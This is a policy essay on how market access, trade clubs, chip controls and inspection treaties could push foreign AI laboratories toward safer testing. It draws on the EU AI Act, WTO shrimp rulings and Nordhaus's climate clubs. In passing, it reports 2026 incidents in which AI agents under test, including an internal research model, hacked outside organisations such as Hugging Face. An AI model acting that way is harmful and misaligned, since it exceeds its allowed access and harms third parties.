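A government that fears careless laboratories abroad can make a careful process a condition of selling in its market, if that market is large enough, without the agreement of the countries that host them, much as the United States made double hulls a condition of entering its ports. This costs the government little, because foreign companies and their customers pay for most of the extra care. The European Union has come closest to trying this with AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all want to sell to its roughly 450 million people.

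### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the EU's power to set rules for companies worldwide without negotiating with anyone. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) builds on her work and distinguishes two forms of the effect. It is de facto when companies follow EU rules in other countries too, and de jure when other governments copy the rules. The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, had both forms of the effect.

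Like the California effect, the de facto effect needs a market too valuable for companies to leave. The rules must also be stricter than those elsewhere, and the regulator must be competent to write and enforce them. Customers must keep buying even if compliance makes the product somewhat worse or more expensive. Finally, it must be costly to make a separate version for that market. A developer can easily label AI-generated pictures for European users alone, but if a rule changes how it trains a model, it would have to train a second model to offer a separate European version.

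This last condition is promising for laboratory safety. If a developer tests a model thoroughly and protects its files from theft in order to sell the model in Europe, people in Kenya and Brazil are safer too, because the developer can't guard the files for Europeans and leave them unguarded for everyone else.

Siegmann and Anderljung wrote when the AI Act was only a proposal, and they tentatively forecast both effects for parts of it. They were most confident about some of the products that the proposal called "high-risk", such as medical devices and certain systems for managing workers. High-risk products as a whole made up an estimated 5 to 15 percent of the EU's AI market. Siegmann and Anderljung thought general-purpose models might be affected too, and that lawmakers might add rules for them. They thought China was more likely than the United States to copy the EU.

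Lawmakers did add those rules, but the EU has postponed most of the high-risk rules, so the part of the forecast made with the most confidence is still untested. The big American developers mostly apply one safety framework to their models everywhere, as we would expect from a de facto effect, but OpenAI and Anthropic published theirs in 2023, before the Act became law. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, places extra duties on high-impact uses and the largest models, as the EU's does.

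*EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* (Stan, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in September that the United States was reaching the same protections through its courts and state laws. The United States may be responding to similar worries more than imitating the EU. California's law is clearer than the EU's on internal use.

### What the AI Act requires of a foreign developer

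The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to any developer that places one on the EU market, wherever its headquarters are. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer quoted by The Next Web, says that "a US address does not put a lab outside the EU regulator's reach". Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* lists the Commission's examples of placing a model on the market, which include offering it through an app or a cloud service and uploading its files to a public repository. Giving a model away also counts as placing it on the market.

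Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers of the most powerful models who don't sign must show another way that they meet the Act's duties. Before release, a signatory assesses the model for dangers such as loss of control and cyberattacks, secures the model's files and sends the Commission a report. The report must describe how the company has used the model, including any use in developing other models. After release, the signatory keeps monitoring the model, updates the report and reports serious incidents to the authorities, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

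The Code covers a model's whole life, which the Commission counts from the start of the main training run, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Signatories may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if they find its risks acceptable. On paper, then, the EU already makes a careful process a condition of sale.

These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets inspectors ask for the model's weights, the computers that run it and every kind of access the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer switch off logging so that it can't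 see what they tried. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market after only a preliminary finding that the company broke the law.

Even with these powers, inspectors can't tell from the model whether engineers read past alerts from their monitoring system. They need records for that, which the company keeps. The Commission also has few people for the work. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that 40 of the office's staff work on AI safety.

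### Does the Act cover models that stay in-house?

The Act doesn't explicitly mention internal deployment, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers it. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviews the arguments on both sides. Much depends on the difference between a model and an AI system, which is a model together with the software, tools and permissions that let it act.

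The case for coverage starts with the Act's rules on systems, which apply when a company puts a system into service, including by supplying it for its own use in the EU. An American developer that gives a coding agent to its engineers in Dublin arguably does this. The Act also applies to foreign systems if people use their output in the EU, so a research agent that runs entirely in California could be covered if the company's staff in Munich worked with its results.

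The first objection is that the EU AI Act covers a general-purpose model only once the developer places it on the market. The definition excludes models used before then for research, development or prototyping. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, also exempts a company's own model used for purely internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

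Pistillo answers by citing another sentence of the same recital, under which a company's own model counts as being on the market once the company builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A model must be part of such a system to do much useful work in a laboratory, because it needs access to code and computers. If these models didn't count, he adds, the Act would cover internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but not those built on the most powerful ones.

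According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the duties apply to at least some internal use, namely use that is essential to a product or service for others or that affects people's rights in the EU. A model that writes most of the code for a commercial chatbot might well be essential to it, but the case is weaker for a model that helps design a successor the company may never sell.

The Act also exempts AI that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo considers this exemption narrow, because the Act treats research aimed at products separately. To tell the two apart, he borrows from the EU's chemicals law, which defines "scientific" research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, a small model that researchers train to deceive so that they can study deception would be exempt, but an agent that improves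 the training of the next commercial model would not. He concedes that the line is blurry, because some science, such as particle physics, is done on an enormous scale, and basic AI research can end up in a product.

A different exemption matters more for the accidents of 2026, which involved models that were being tested. The Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a company puts a model into service or on the market. If the company later sells the model, its duties arguably cover the earlier tests, but they may not if it never does. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, notes that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face hack, according to OpenAI's technical report, and warns companies not to assume that the Act exempts such models.

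| What the developer does | Narrow reading of the Act | Pistillo's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Tests a model, then sells it in the EU | Covered once on sale, but earlier tests may be exempt | Covered, including earlier development |
| Uses a model only in-house, with staff in the EU | Covered only if essential to a product or if it affects people's rights | Covered |
| Uses a model only in-house, with no staff or output in the EU | Not covered | Probably not covered |
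| Tests a model that it never uses or sells | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| Builds a small model only to study deception | Not covered | Not covered |

Even if the courts adopt Pistillo's reading, a developer could avoid its effect by keeping the model and its results away from staff in the EU. If 100 of its 5,000 employees work there, excluding them is far less disruptive than making the other 4,900 wait.

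### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission is now testing how far the Act reaches. On 31 July it was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about the hacking incidents (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Reuters). In late August it used its new powers for the first time, demanding information from leading developers about security, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Euractiv).

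OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports this, citing Euronews, and describes the questions that Virkkunen said the office was asking developers. The questions are all about process and cover outside evaluation, how developers monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

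On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies two days later. The Commission had asked whether the models hit any organisations in the EU. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but some lawyers believe the exemptions exclude testing from the rules.

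If the Commission fines a company over a test and the courts uphold the fine, every developer that sells in Europe will have a reason to isolate its test machines properly. If the Commission loses, developers will know that the Act does not cover their tests. The accidents happened after the Act's duties took effect but before the Commission could impose fines, so the duties alone did not prevent them.

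### How a developer can avoid the rules

Suppose a developer makes $10 billion a year in profit from the EU, out of $100 billion in worldwide revenue, and the EU requires an extra month of testing before release. The largest possible fine is $3 billion. Delaying the model everywhere for a month would cost $10 billion, as in the earlier example. Delaying it only in Europe would cost at most about $0.8 billion, a month of European profits. The developer would therefore delay the model only in Europe, and Europeans would still be exposed to any harm it caused while running in American data centres.

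Companies do withhold products from Europe. In 2024 Meta chose not to release a new, image-capable version of its Llama model in the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. The Next Web reports that the EU asked for access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026. Anthropic had kept the model off the general market, so the EU could not threaten to block its sales.

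A Chinese developer that gives its model files away may have so little revenue in Europe that it can ignore a fine, and the EU can hardly stop people from downloading the files. A state project is even harder to influence, because a government that builds a model for its own military or intelligence agencies sells nothing abroad, and the AI Act exempts military and national security uses.

The developers' home government can also retaliate. After the EU fined Google $1 billion under a different law in July, President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs. European officials deciding whether to bar an American model have to consider what European carmakers might lose if the US retaliates. They also face pressure from European developers, who would have to follow the same rules.

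### Shrimp and steel

Governments have sometimes used border measures to change how foreigners produce things. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules make this difficult, because a country must generally treat an imported product no worse than a similar domestic one, and two products can count as similar even if they were made very differently. But the rules allow exceptions, for instance to protect health or conserve natural resources.

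In 1989 Congress banned imports of shrimp from countries whose shrimping methods drowned sea turtles. American boats already had to fit their nets with a grid and an escape hatch for turtles. US officials couldn't tell from a shrimp how it had been caught, so they certified foreign countries' turtle-protection programmes instead of inspecting shrimp. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO.

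In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges accepted that the United States could restrict trade to protect turtles, noting that the species migrated through American waters. But they objected that it had given Caribbean countries three years to adapt and the Asian countries only about four months, had negotiated seriously with only some governments, and had insisted on essentially the American method. The United States then agreed to accept other equally effective methods and offered to negotiate with the Asian countries. Malaysia challenged the revised policy, and the judges upheld it in 2001.

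A country that restricted foreign AI over laboratory safety could make a similar argument, because a laboratory accident abroad could hurt its own citizens. It would have to apply the same rules to its own developers and accept equally effective foreign methods. Access to a model over the internet is probably a service, covered by a separate WTO agreement, but that agreement has a similar exception for protecting human life. Any legal victory might be hard to enforce, because the WTO's appeal body stopped working in 2019 after the United States blocked new appointments.

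The EU's carbon border charge makes importers pay for how a product was made instead of banning the product. Since January 2026, importers of steel, cement, aluminium and a few other goods have been liable for the carbon dioxide that factories emitted in making them. Making a tonne of steel emits about 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide in a blast furnace and perhaps 0.4 tonnes in an electric furnace using scrap. Once the scheme is fully phased in, in 2034, a carbon price of €80 a tonne would mean a charge of €160 on the blast-furnace steel and €32 on the scrap-based steel. The importer can deduct any carbon price the producer has already paid at home, which gives foreign governments a reason to introduce one and keep the money. Turkey passed a law for its own carbon market in 2025.

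The EU's carbon border scheme deals with hidden processes by charging importers according to a default value, set high, when a factory doesn't provide independently checked figures. A regulator could likewise presume that a laboratory is careless until outside inspectors have shown otherwise. But there is no unit for measuring a laboratory's carelessness comparable to tonnes of carbon.

Producers can also get around the charge. A steelmaker with one clean plant and one dirty one can send the clean steel to Europe and sell the dirty steel elsewhere, without cutting its emissions. The United States faced the same problem with shrimp. At first it refused even shrimp caught in nets with escape hatches if the exporting country wasn't certified, so that fleets couldn't use the hatches only when fishing for the American market. The WTO judges criticised this, and the United States began accepting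 individual shipments of shrimp caught with hatches.

An AI developer that sells a carefully tested model in Europe and uses a riskier one at home is doing what the steelmaker does. To prevent this, the EU would have to let a company sell any model in Europe only if it was careful with all its models, including those it never released. Bank regulators already do something similar. The United States generally won't let a foreign bank open a branch unless authorities in its home country supervise the entire bank.

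Under a condition like this, the developer in the example would risk all $10 billion of its annual European profit if it was careless in-house. That would easily be enough to make it seal its test machines and monitor its internal models, but barely enough to make it delay a new model by a month.

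## Would a club of strict countries draw others in?

One large market can make foreign developers seal their test machines, but it probably can't make them hold back a new model for a month. A group of strict countries could threaten much larger losses. But it would first have to keep its own members, and economists who study environmental treaties have found that this is hard.

### Small or shallow

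No court or police force can make a country sign a treaty or stay in it. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, concluded that an agreement can achieve very little if each country belongs to it only while that serves its own interests, at least when many countries share the resource. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, reports that almost all later studies agree, finding that coalitions tend to be "small or shallow", meaning that either few countries join, or many join and promise little more than they would have done anyway.

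The reason is that each member compares staying with leaving, assuming the others stay. Suppose ten identical countries have one laboratory each, and each country bears a tenth of any harm. As in the harm-share model, a week of testing prevents $1 billion of harm worldwide, so it saves each country $100 million. Acting alone, each country tests for one week. If all ten agree to count harm to the other members as well as their own, each tests for ten weeks. Each then pays $5 billion for testing and avoids $10 billion of harm, a net gain of $5 billion.

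Now one country leaves. The other nine keep their agreement but stop counting the harm to the country that left, so they test for nine weeks each. The leaver goes back to one week of testing, which costs it $50 million, and still avoids $8.2 billion of harm. Its net gain rises from $5 billion to $8.15 billion. The remaining members have the same incentive to leave, and countries keep leaving until only two or three are left.

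A shallow treaty lasts longer. If it required one day of testing beyond the week each country would do anyway, membership would cost a country only about $1 million more than the extra testing saved it at home. Few countries would bother to leave, but the treaty would achieve very little.

This is less discouraging for AI than for the climate, because nearly all the leading laboratories are in two countries, the United States and China. If either left a pact between them, the pact would end, and the leaver would have nothing to free-ride on. But the two countries have only about a fifth of the world's people. If they counted only the harm to their own two populations, they would test for about two weeks, rather than the ten they would choose if they counted the harm to everyone.

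### Nordhaus's climate club

A club makes staying out more expensive. In Nordhaus's design, each member keeps its domestic carbon price at or above a common target, such as $25 a ton, through a tax or tradable permits. Members also charge a uniform tariff on everything they import from non-members. He tested 44 versions using a model of 15 countries and regions, with target prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton and tariffs from zero to 10 percent.

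In one example, the other rich countries have joined at $25 a ton and the United States is deciding whether to follow. Without a tariff, it gains $7 billion a year by staying out, because it benefits from foreign cuts and spends almost nothing. If it joins, it loses $1.2 billion. With a 4 percent tariff, it loses $8.6 billion a year outside the club and gains $35.5 billion inside. Most of that gain comes from charging the tariff on the countries that are still outside. (A large importer can profit from a small tariff because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep their customers.)

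Without a tariff on outsiders, no country joined the club in Nordhaus's model, and a coalition that began with the rich countries bound by targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, collapsed in every run. At a carbon price of $25 a ton, a tariff of about 3 percent was enough for the club to capture all the potential gains from cooperation. At $50, the club needed a 5 percent tariff to capture more than nine tenths of them. At $100, even a 10 percent tariff did not bring every country in.

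The club fails at high carbon prices because joining becomes more expensive, while the tariff on countries that stay out does no more harm than before. A country that bears a tenth of the damage would choose a price of $2.50 by itself when the target is $25, and $10 when the target is $100. To join, it would have to raise its price by $22.50 in the first case and $90 in the second, and each further cut in emissions is more expensive than the last.

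An AI club would have the same trouble with long delays. If the United States were the only rich country outside the club, the 4 percent tariff would cost it $15.6 billion a year in trade, at 2011 prices. In the earlier example, delaying one new model for a month cost $10 billion. By that rough comparison, the tariff would be enough to make a government accept one such delay a year but not two, and it would easily be enough to make it accept monitoring and audits.

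Nordhaus put the tariff on all goods because a charge on the carbon in traded goods would miss most emissions. The United States exports less than 1 percent of its electricity, so a carbon charge at the border gives its coal-fired power stations almost no reason to cut emissions. A border charge on AI products would likewise miss a model that its developer uses only in-house. A tariff on all goods would still penalize the developer's country, but unrelated exporters, such as soybean farmers, would bear the cost of the developer's carelessness.

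The model leaves out two things that matter for AI. The first is retaliation by outsiders, which the model rules out by assuming that the climate treaty would come with changes to trade law that forbid it. The second is a threshold beyond which damage becomes catastrophic. In the model, damage rises steadily with emissions, but Nordhaus notes that such a threshold could make coalitions unstable, with groups of countries moving in and out.

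### The Montreal Protocol

Countries have used trade measures against outsiders very successfully at least once. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. From 1990, members could not import CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. Members also agreed to refuse outsiders' refrigerators and air conditioners that contained CFCs. Outsiders that could show they were meeting the limits were exempt from the restrictions.

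A country outside the treaty would therefore have lost both suppliers and customers, and would have lost more of them as each new member joined. Poorer countries also got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help pay for the change. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Eventually every member of the United Nations ratified the treaty.

Trade measures were only part of the reason countries joined the Montreal Protocol. American officials estimated that the United States would gain many times the cost even if it acted alone, because thinner ozone meant more skin cancer at home. Chemical companies could also make substitutes. The great powers have no comparable consensus about the danger from AI.

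The Protocol also had trouble restricting goods based on how they were made. Electronics factories cleaned circuit boards with CFCs, which left nothing in the finished product for a customs officer to find. The treaty required its members to consider banning imports of such goods from non-members too, and in 1993 they decided a ban wasn't feasible.

### A penalty in the two-country game

In the two-country game with g at 10, a country gains 2.16 by being lax if its rival is strict and 2.8 if its rival is lax. A penalty of 3 on laxity outweighs either gain. Countries without laboratories could impose it on any lax country, and so could a strict rival, but a lax rival presumably would not.

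| What the countries do | A's expected loss with no penalty | With a penalty of 3 from other countries | With a penalty of 3 from a strict rival only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are lax | 19 | 22 | 19 |
| Only A is strict | 21.8 | 21.8 | 21.8 |
| Only B is strict | 11.8 | 14.8 | 14.8 |
| Both are strict | 13.96 | 13.96 | 13.96 |

If other countries impose the penalty for being lax, A and B each do better by being strict, whatever the other does. Both become strict, and neither incurs the penalty. If only a strict rival would impose it, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. Both being strict is then stable, but so is both being lax, and if they start out lax, one has to become strict before the other.

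A reward of 3 for strict countries, such as access to better chips, would change the incentives in the same way as the penalty, but someone would have to keep providing it. The penalty also works in the race to lead when g is 2 and a lead is worth 8, because the gains from laxity are the same. But if a lead is worth 20, the penalty has to exceed 14.8.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

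*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a club built around a new International AI Organization, which would check whether each country has adopted minimum rules for its AI developers and can enforce them. Members would refuse goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips and other inputs.

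The model for such a club is civil aviation, where a United Nations agency audits how well each government supervises its airlines. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a government falls short of the UN agency's standards, it can, without having to inspect every aircraft, bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States.

Certifying countries suits laboratory safety because it covers the whole laboratory. Trager and colleagues sketch one version in which governments would license the development of frontier models as well as their release, so a company could not escape the rules by keeping a model in-house. Governments would also license large data centres, which could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. National regulators would inspect developers, who would not have to show their secrets to foreigners. A small country could ask the international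 organisation to monitor companies for it.

Punishing outsiders is itself a public good, since every member benefits from the punishment and each would rather leave it to the others. Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification. A member that kept trading freely with an uncertified country would lose its own certificate, so enforcement would happen by default. They warn that if an important member left, others might follow and the rule could break down.

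The import ban would be hard to enforce on goods, because a customs officer can't tell whether an uncertified model helped to design a car. Refusing AI services sold directly from an uncertified country would be much easier, but it would miss models that developers never release. Withholding inputs, the other half of the proposal, is therefore more promising.

### Chips, computing power and models as rewards

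Access to advanced chips is a good incentive to join a club because developers need the chips for in-house work as much as for products, and few companies can make them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, that would restrict non-members' access to the most advanced chips. It also proposes an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies, which could make shared models a benefit of membership.

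*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further, with a draft treaty that would normally forbid members from selling AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries outside the agreement. The paper cites the precedent of CoCom, the committee through which Western countries coordinated controls on exports to the communist bloc during the Cold War. Coordination matters because a country that can't buy from one member will try another.

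The United States came close to such a club in January 2025. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies had preferential access to advanced chips, countries under an American arms embargo had almost none, and all other countries faced caps. The trade-law summary *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* says the rule was meant to give access to those "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations". These mitigations were mainly meant to protect chips and model files.

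Several allies were offended to be placed in the middle tier. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally removed most of the rule, including the controls on model files.

### American chip policy today

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still decides which foreign buyers can have advanced American chips. Its conditions cover the buyer's nationality, the number of chips and who might get hold of them. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licenses to export certain chips to China.

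The conditions in the Federal Register on chip exports to China protect American buyers first. An exporter must show that sales to China won't delay orders in the United States, and shipments of a chip to China can't exceed half the number shipped to American customers. Chinese buyers must also screen the people who use the chips remotely.

Another rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, deals with companies that rent computing power instead of buying chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because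 BIS fears that buyers there will pass them on.

The export controls give Chinese officials no reason to order more testing, because a Chinese laboratory with the best safety process in the world would need the same licences as the most careless one. In the game, a penalty that China faces whether it is strict or lax doesn't affect which it chooses. The controls may still make the world safer by slowing Chinese developers down, or more dangerous by convincing Beijing that it has to catch up.

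A safety condition would be easy to write into BIS's chip licences, such as a requirement that a laboratory admit outside evaluators, but BIS would have to know whether the laboratory complied. The present controls already depend on information that nobody fully has. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), they do not themselves provide any way to verify how a buyer uses its chips or detect resale through other countries.

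### The strongest countries hold the rewards

*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI. The countries whose laboratories most need binding rules therefore also control most of what a club could offer. An American-led club could reward or punish Malaysia and France, but neither has a laboratory as dangerous as the leading American ones. To bind the American laboratories, the United States would have to accept the club's rules itself, and so far it has asked its developers only for voluntary promises.

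The reward China would most want is chips, which the United States withholds to protect its lead. A bargain is still possible on the figures used for the race. Each country is better off by 13.04 when both are strict than when both are lax, so the United States could give China chips worth 3 and still gain, provided that it lost less than 13.04 in advantage by doing so. A government that believes a lead will settle the whole contest would expect to lose more than that. It would also worry that China might take the chips and stay lax.

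Other countries could try to form a club without the United States or China. They have large markets, and a few make things both powers need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, a Taiwanese company makes most of those chips, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory used with them. Together, these places could in theory stop supplying any country whose AI laboratories are careless. But they depend on the United States for military protection, and their factories use American technology, which gives the US government a legal claim to control their exports.

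They would also have to agree on a standard. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that these governments regulate mostly the same subjects and draw on the same few international documents, but differ in nearly everything else. Only the EU and South Korea identify the models they regulate by combining a property of the model itself with a numerical threshold. The others can't easily require the same thing of a powerful in-house model, because many of them don't single out powerful models.

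Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that small and middle powers negotiate guarantees of access to foreign models and pool their resources in regional projects, to protect themselves from being cut off. These measures could also make a club less vulnerable to American pressure. But a pooled project that built frontier models would add another place where an accident could happen. It would help safety most if its members held it to the rules they wanted others to follow, which would also show that the rules were practical.

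### Retaliation and exit

A country that a club punishes can retaliate. China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, which are used in motors, missiles and chipmaking equipment. It restricted exports of some of them in April 2025, after the United States raised tariffs, and announced much broader controls that October. Within weeks the two governments agreed to a truce in which China suspended the October controls for a year and the United States suspended some of its own export restrictions.

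Retaliation makes a club's threats harder to believe. Suppose the members would each lose 2 if China retaliated. If the threat works, they avoid this loss and gain a strict Chinese laboratory. But if China stays lax anyway, they are better off dropping the punishment, and China knows this in advance. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warned that strong trade restrictions "may lack credibility and legitimacy". Nordhaus's tariff threats are easier to believe because tariffs benefit the countries that charge them, whereas refusing to sell chips costs the seller money every month.

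A country can also become independent of the club. GPS, the American satellite navigation system, was free, but the United States could switch it off in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that this possibility alone led Europe, Russia and China to spend tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. They expect something similar with AI after the American export order of June 2026. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans quickly enough, so it turned off two models for everyone. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

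China has been working towards independence in chips for years. In 2025 its regulators discouraged companies from buying the Nvidia chips that Washington still allowed them to have. If access to American chips as a reward for strictness is worth 3 to China, it outweighs the 2.16 China would gain by being lax while the United States was strict. If Chinese chips improve until that access is worth only 1.5, the reward is too small. Withholding chips now gives China more reason to develop its own, so the United States may be reducing the value of the reward without having asked for anything in return.

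Access to models is losing value too, because Chinese developers give some of theirs away. Woodward and Rogoyski describe British and American government tests of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that anyone can download. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. A country that can download Kimi K3 still gains something from access to the American models, but it has less to lose by staying outside the club.

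### Would a club entrench the strong?

Countries outside such clubs object that safety is a pretext for keeping them behind. World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by a China-based international organisation, criticises countries for pursuing strategic advantage through export controls and "technological blockades". It argues that these leave less room for cooperation on safety, and calls for the United Nations to be at the centre of any global system. The objection isn't only Chinese, since one of the two leaders of the group behind the report, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, also co-authored the certification proposal.

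Blomquist and colleagues raise a similar worry, that American restrictions could divide the world into AI "haves" and "have-nots". They add that safety requirements should not stop poorer countries from using AI to reduce poverty. Staff at a Kenyan hospital would have good reason to feel cheated if they lost access to a good diagnostic model because Kenya, which has no frontier AI laboratories, had not passed a law to regulate them.

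A club can avoid much of this by asking for regulation only from countries that have dangerous laboratories. A country without one, such as Kenya, could join by agreeing to the trade measures. It would gain from joining if the measures cost it little, because in the two-country game a country without a laboratory gains at least 7.2 each time a lax laboratory becomes strict. In Nordhaus's model, even regions that stay out of the climate club prefer a modest club to none, because the members' emission cuts are worth more to them than the tariffs cost. Nordhaus would also exempt the poorest countries.

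Money and a share of control would make the offer more convincing. Trager and colleagues want the certifying organisation, or a separate body, to share safe AI technology and spread its benefits, and they would give countries without frontier laboratories seats on its board. But Nordhaus warns that bargaining over payments can break a coalition. If three members share a gain of 300 equally and decisions need a majority, two of them can vote themselves 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer one of them more than 110, so no division is stable. Chips and computing power can be divided as easily as money, so a club that gave each member a negotiated quota would invite the same quarrels.

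## What would a treaty need in order to hold?

A treaty on safety in AI laboratories would have to bring in the countries whose laboratories are dangerous, remove their incentive to cheat, and expose cheating early enough for the others to respond. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 achieved only the first of these. The Soviet Union joined, then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme for almost twenty years, and the other members had no inspectors to send.

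Getting the necessary countries to join is easier for an AI treaty than for a climate treaty, because nearly all the leading AI laboratories are in the United States and China. Each country could also concentrate its inspectors and spies on the other.

Cheating would be harder to expose than it is under a climate treaty. Companies trade fuel openly and governments tax it, so outsiders can estimate a country's emissions from its fuel statistics. There is no similar public record when a laboratory's engineers stop reading their monitoring alerts. Delay in detecting cheating also matters more. A country that secretly burned too much coal for five years would warm the world very slightly, but a laboratory might need only five months of secretly racing ahead to gain a lead that nobody could reverse.

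Thorough inspections make cheating riskier but may also put governments off signing. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) works out when inspections can be strict enough to deter cheating without being too burdensome for two rival countries to accept.

### When only one country holds back

In Gan's model, one country leads and the other is six months behind. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by copying the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops developing stronger AI models, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because there is less and less left to copy.

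Catching up takes twice as long as the lead because the follower gains less each month as the gap shrinks. In a simplified example, the gap starts at 100 points. Each month, copying closes about 13 percent of the remaining gap, and the follower's own research closes another 3.4 points. At first the follower gains almost 17 points a month, a rate that would close the gap in six months. By the time 20 points remain, it gains only 6 a month.

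The leader can pause alone for up to a year without being overtaken. In Gan's earlier model of three laboratories, the best common rule allowed only 0.06% of computing power for capability research. If the leading country imposed that rule on itself while the follower raced, the follower would overtake it after about 13.6 months.

The table gives the probability of a catastrophe anywhere in the world. As in the earlier model, a full-speed race lasts 18 months and the leader's own development carries a 75% risk.

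| What the two countries do | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both race | 80% |
| The leader slows whenever its monthly risk would exceed a ceiling | 97% |
| The leader's researchers may use only models some months old | 87% |
| The leader spends 25% of its computing power on safety, taken from customers | 57% |
| The leader pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% |
| Both pause for 12 months and do safety research | 27% |
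| Both pause for 24 months | 7% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% |

Two of the leader's rules reduce the risk from its own laboratories but make the world less safe. They slow the leader late in the race, when its AI models are most dangerous, and let the follower's less careful laboratories catch up. One of these rules resembles the idea of making developers test a new AI model before using it to build the next. In this model of the race, such a delay backfires if only one country imposes it.

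A joint 12-month pause is hardly safer than a unilateral one. The advantage of an agreement is that the pause can last longer, since neither country is catching up.

These results assume that the first country to finish can end the danger from the second, for instance by defending everyone against the second country's models. If it can't, the risk after a joint 24-month pause is 79% instead of 7%. The delay on using new models then reduces the risk slightly, from 99% to 97%, instead of backfiring.

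### The price of deterring a cheat

A joint pause leaves each country tempted to continue developing AI in secret. Gan gives the outcomes invented values. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control over the world's AI is worth another 4, which the two countries split if neither gets ahead. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's total, and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one cheats and 40% if both race.

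If both countries pause, each gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5. If both race, each gets 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1. If one cheats while the other keeps pausing, the cheater gets 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without inspections both countries race.

Now suppose inspectors may expose the cheating country before it catches up. If they do, the other country restarts its own programme, because racing is worth 1 to it and waiting only 0.6. The cheating country then also gets 1, instead of 3.2. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely exposure reaches 32%, because its expected payoff is then 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no better than complying.

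The amount of monitoring needed depends on how long cheating takes. If inspectors make m findings a month on average and have w months to expose a violation, their chance of doing so is 1 − e^(−mw). When w is 12, an average of one finding every 31 months is enough, and gives about a 32% chance of exposure. If w is halved, inspectors must make findings twice as often to keep the same chance.

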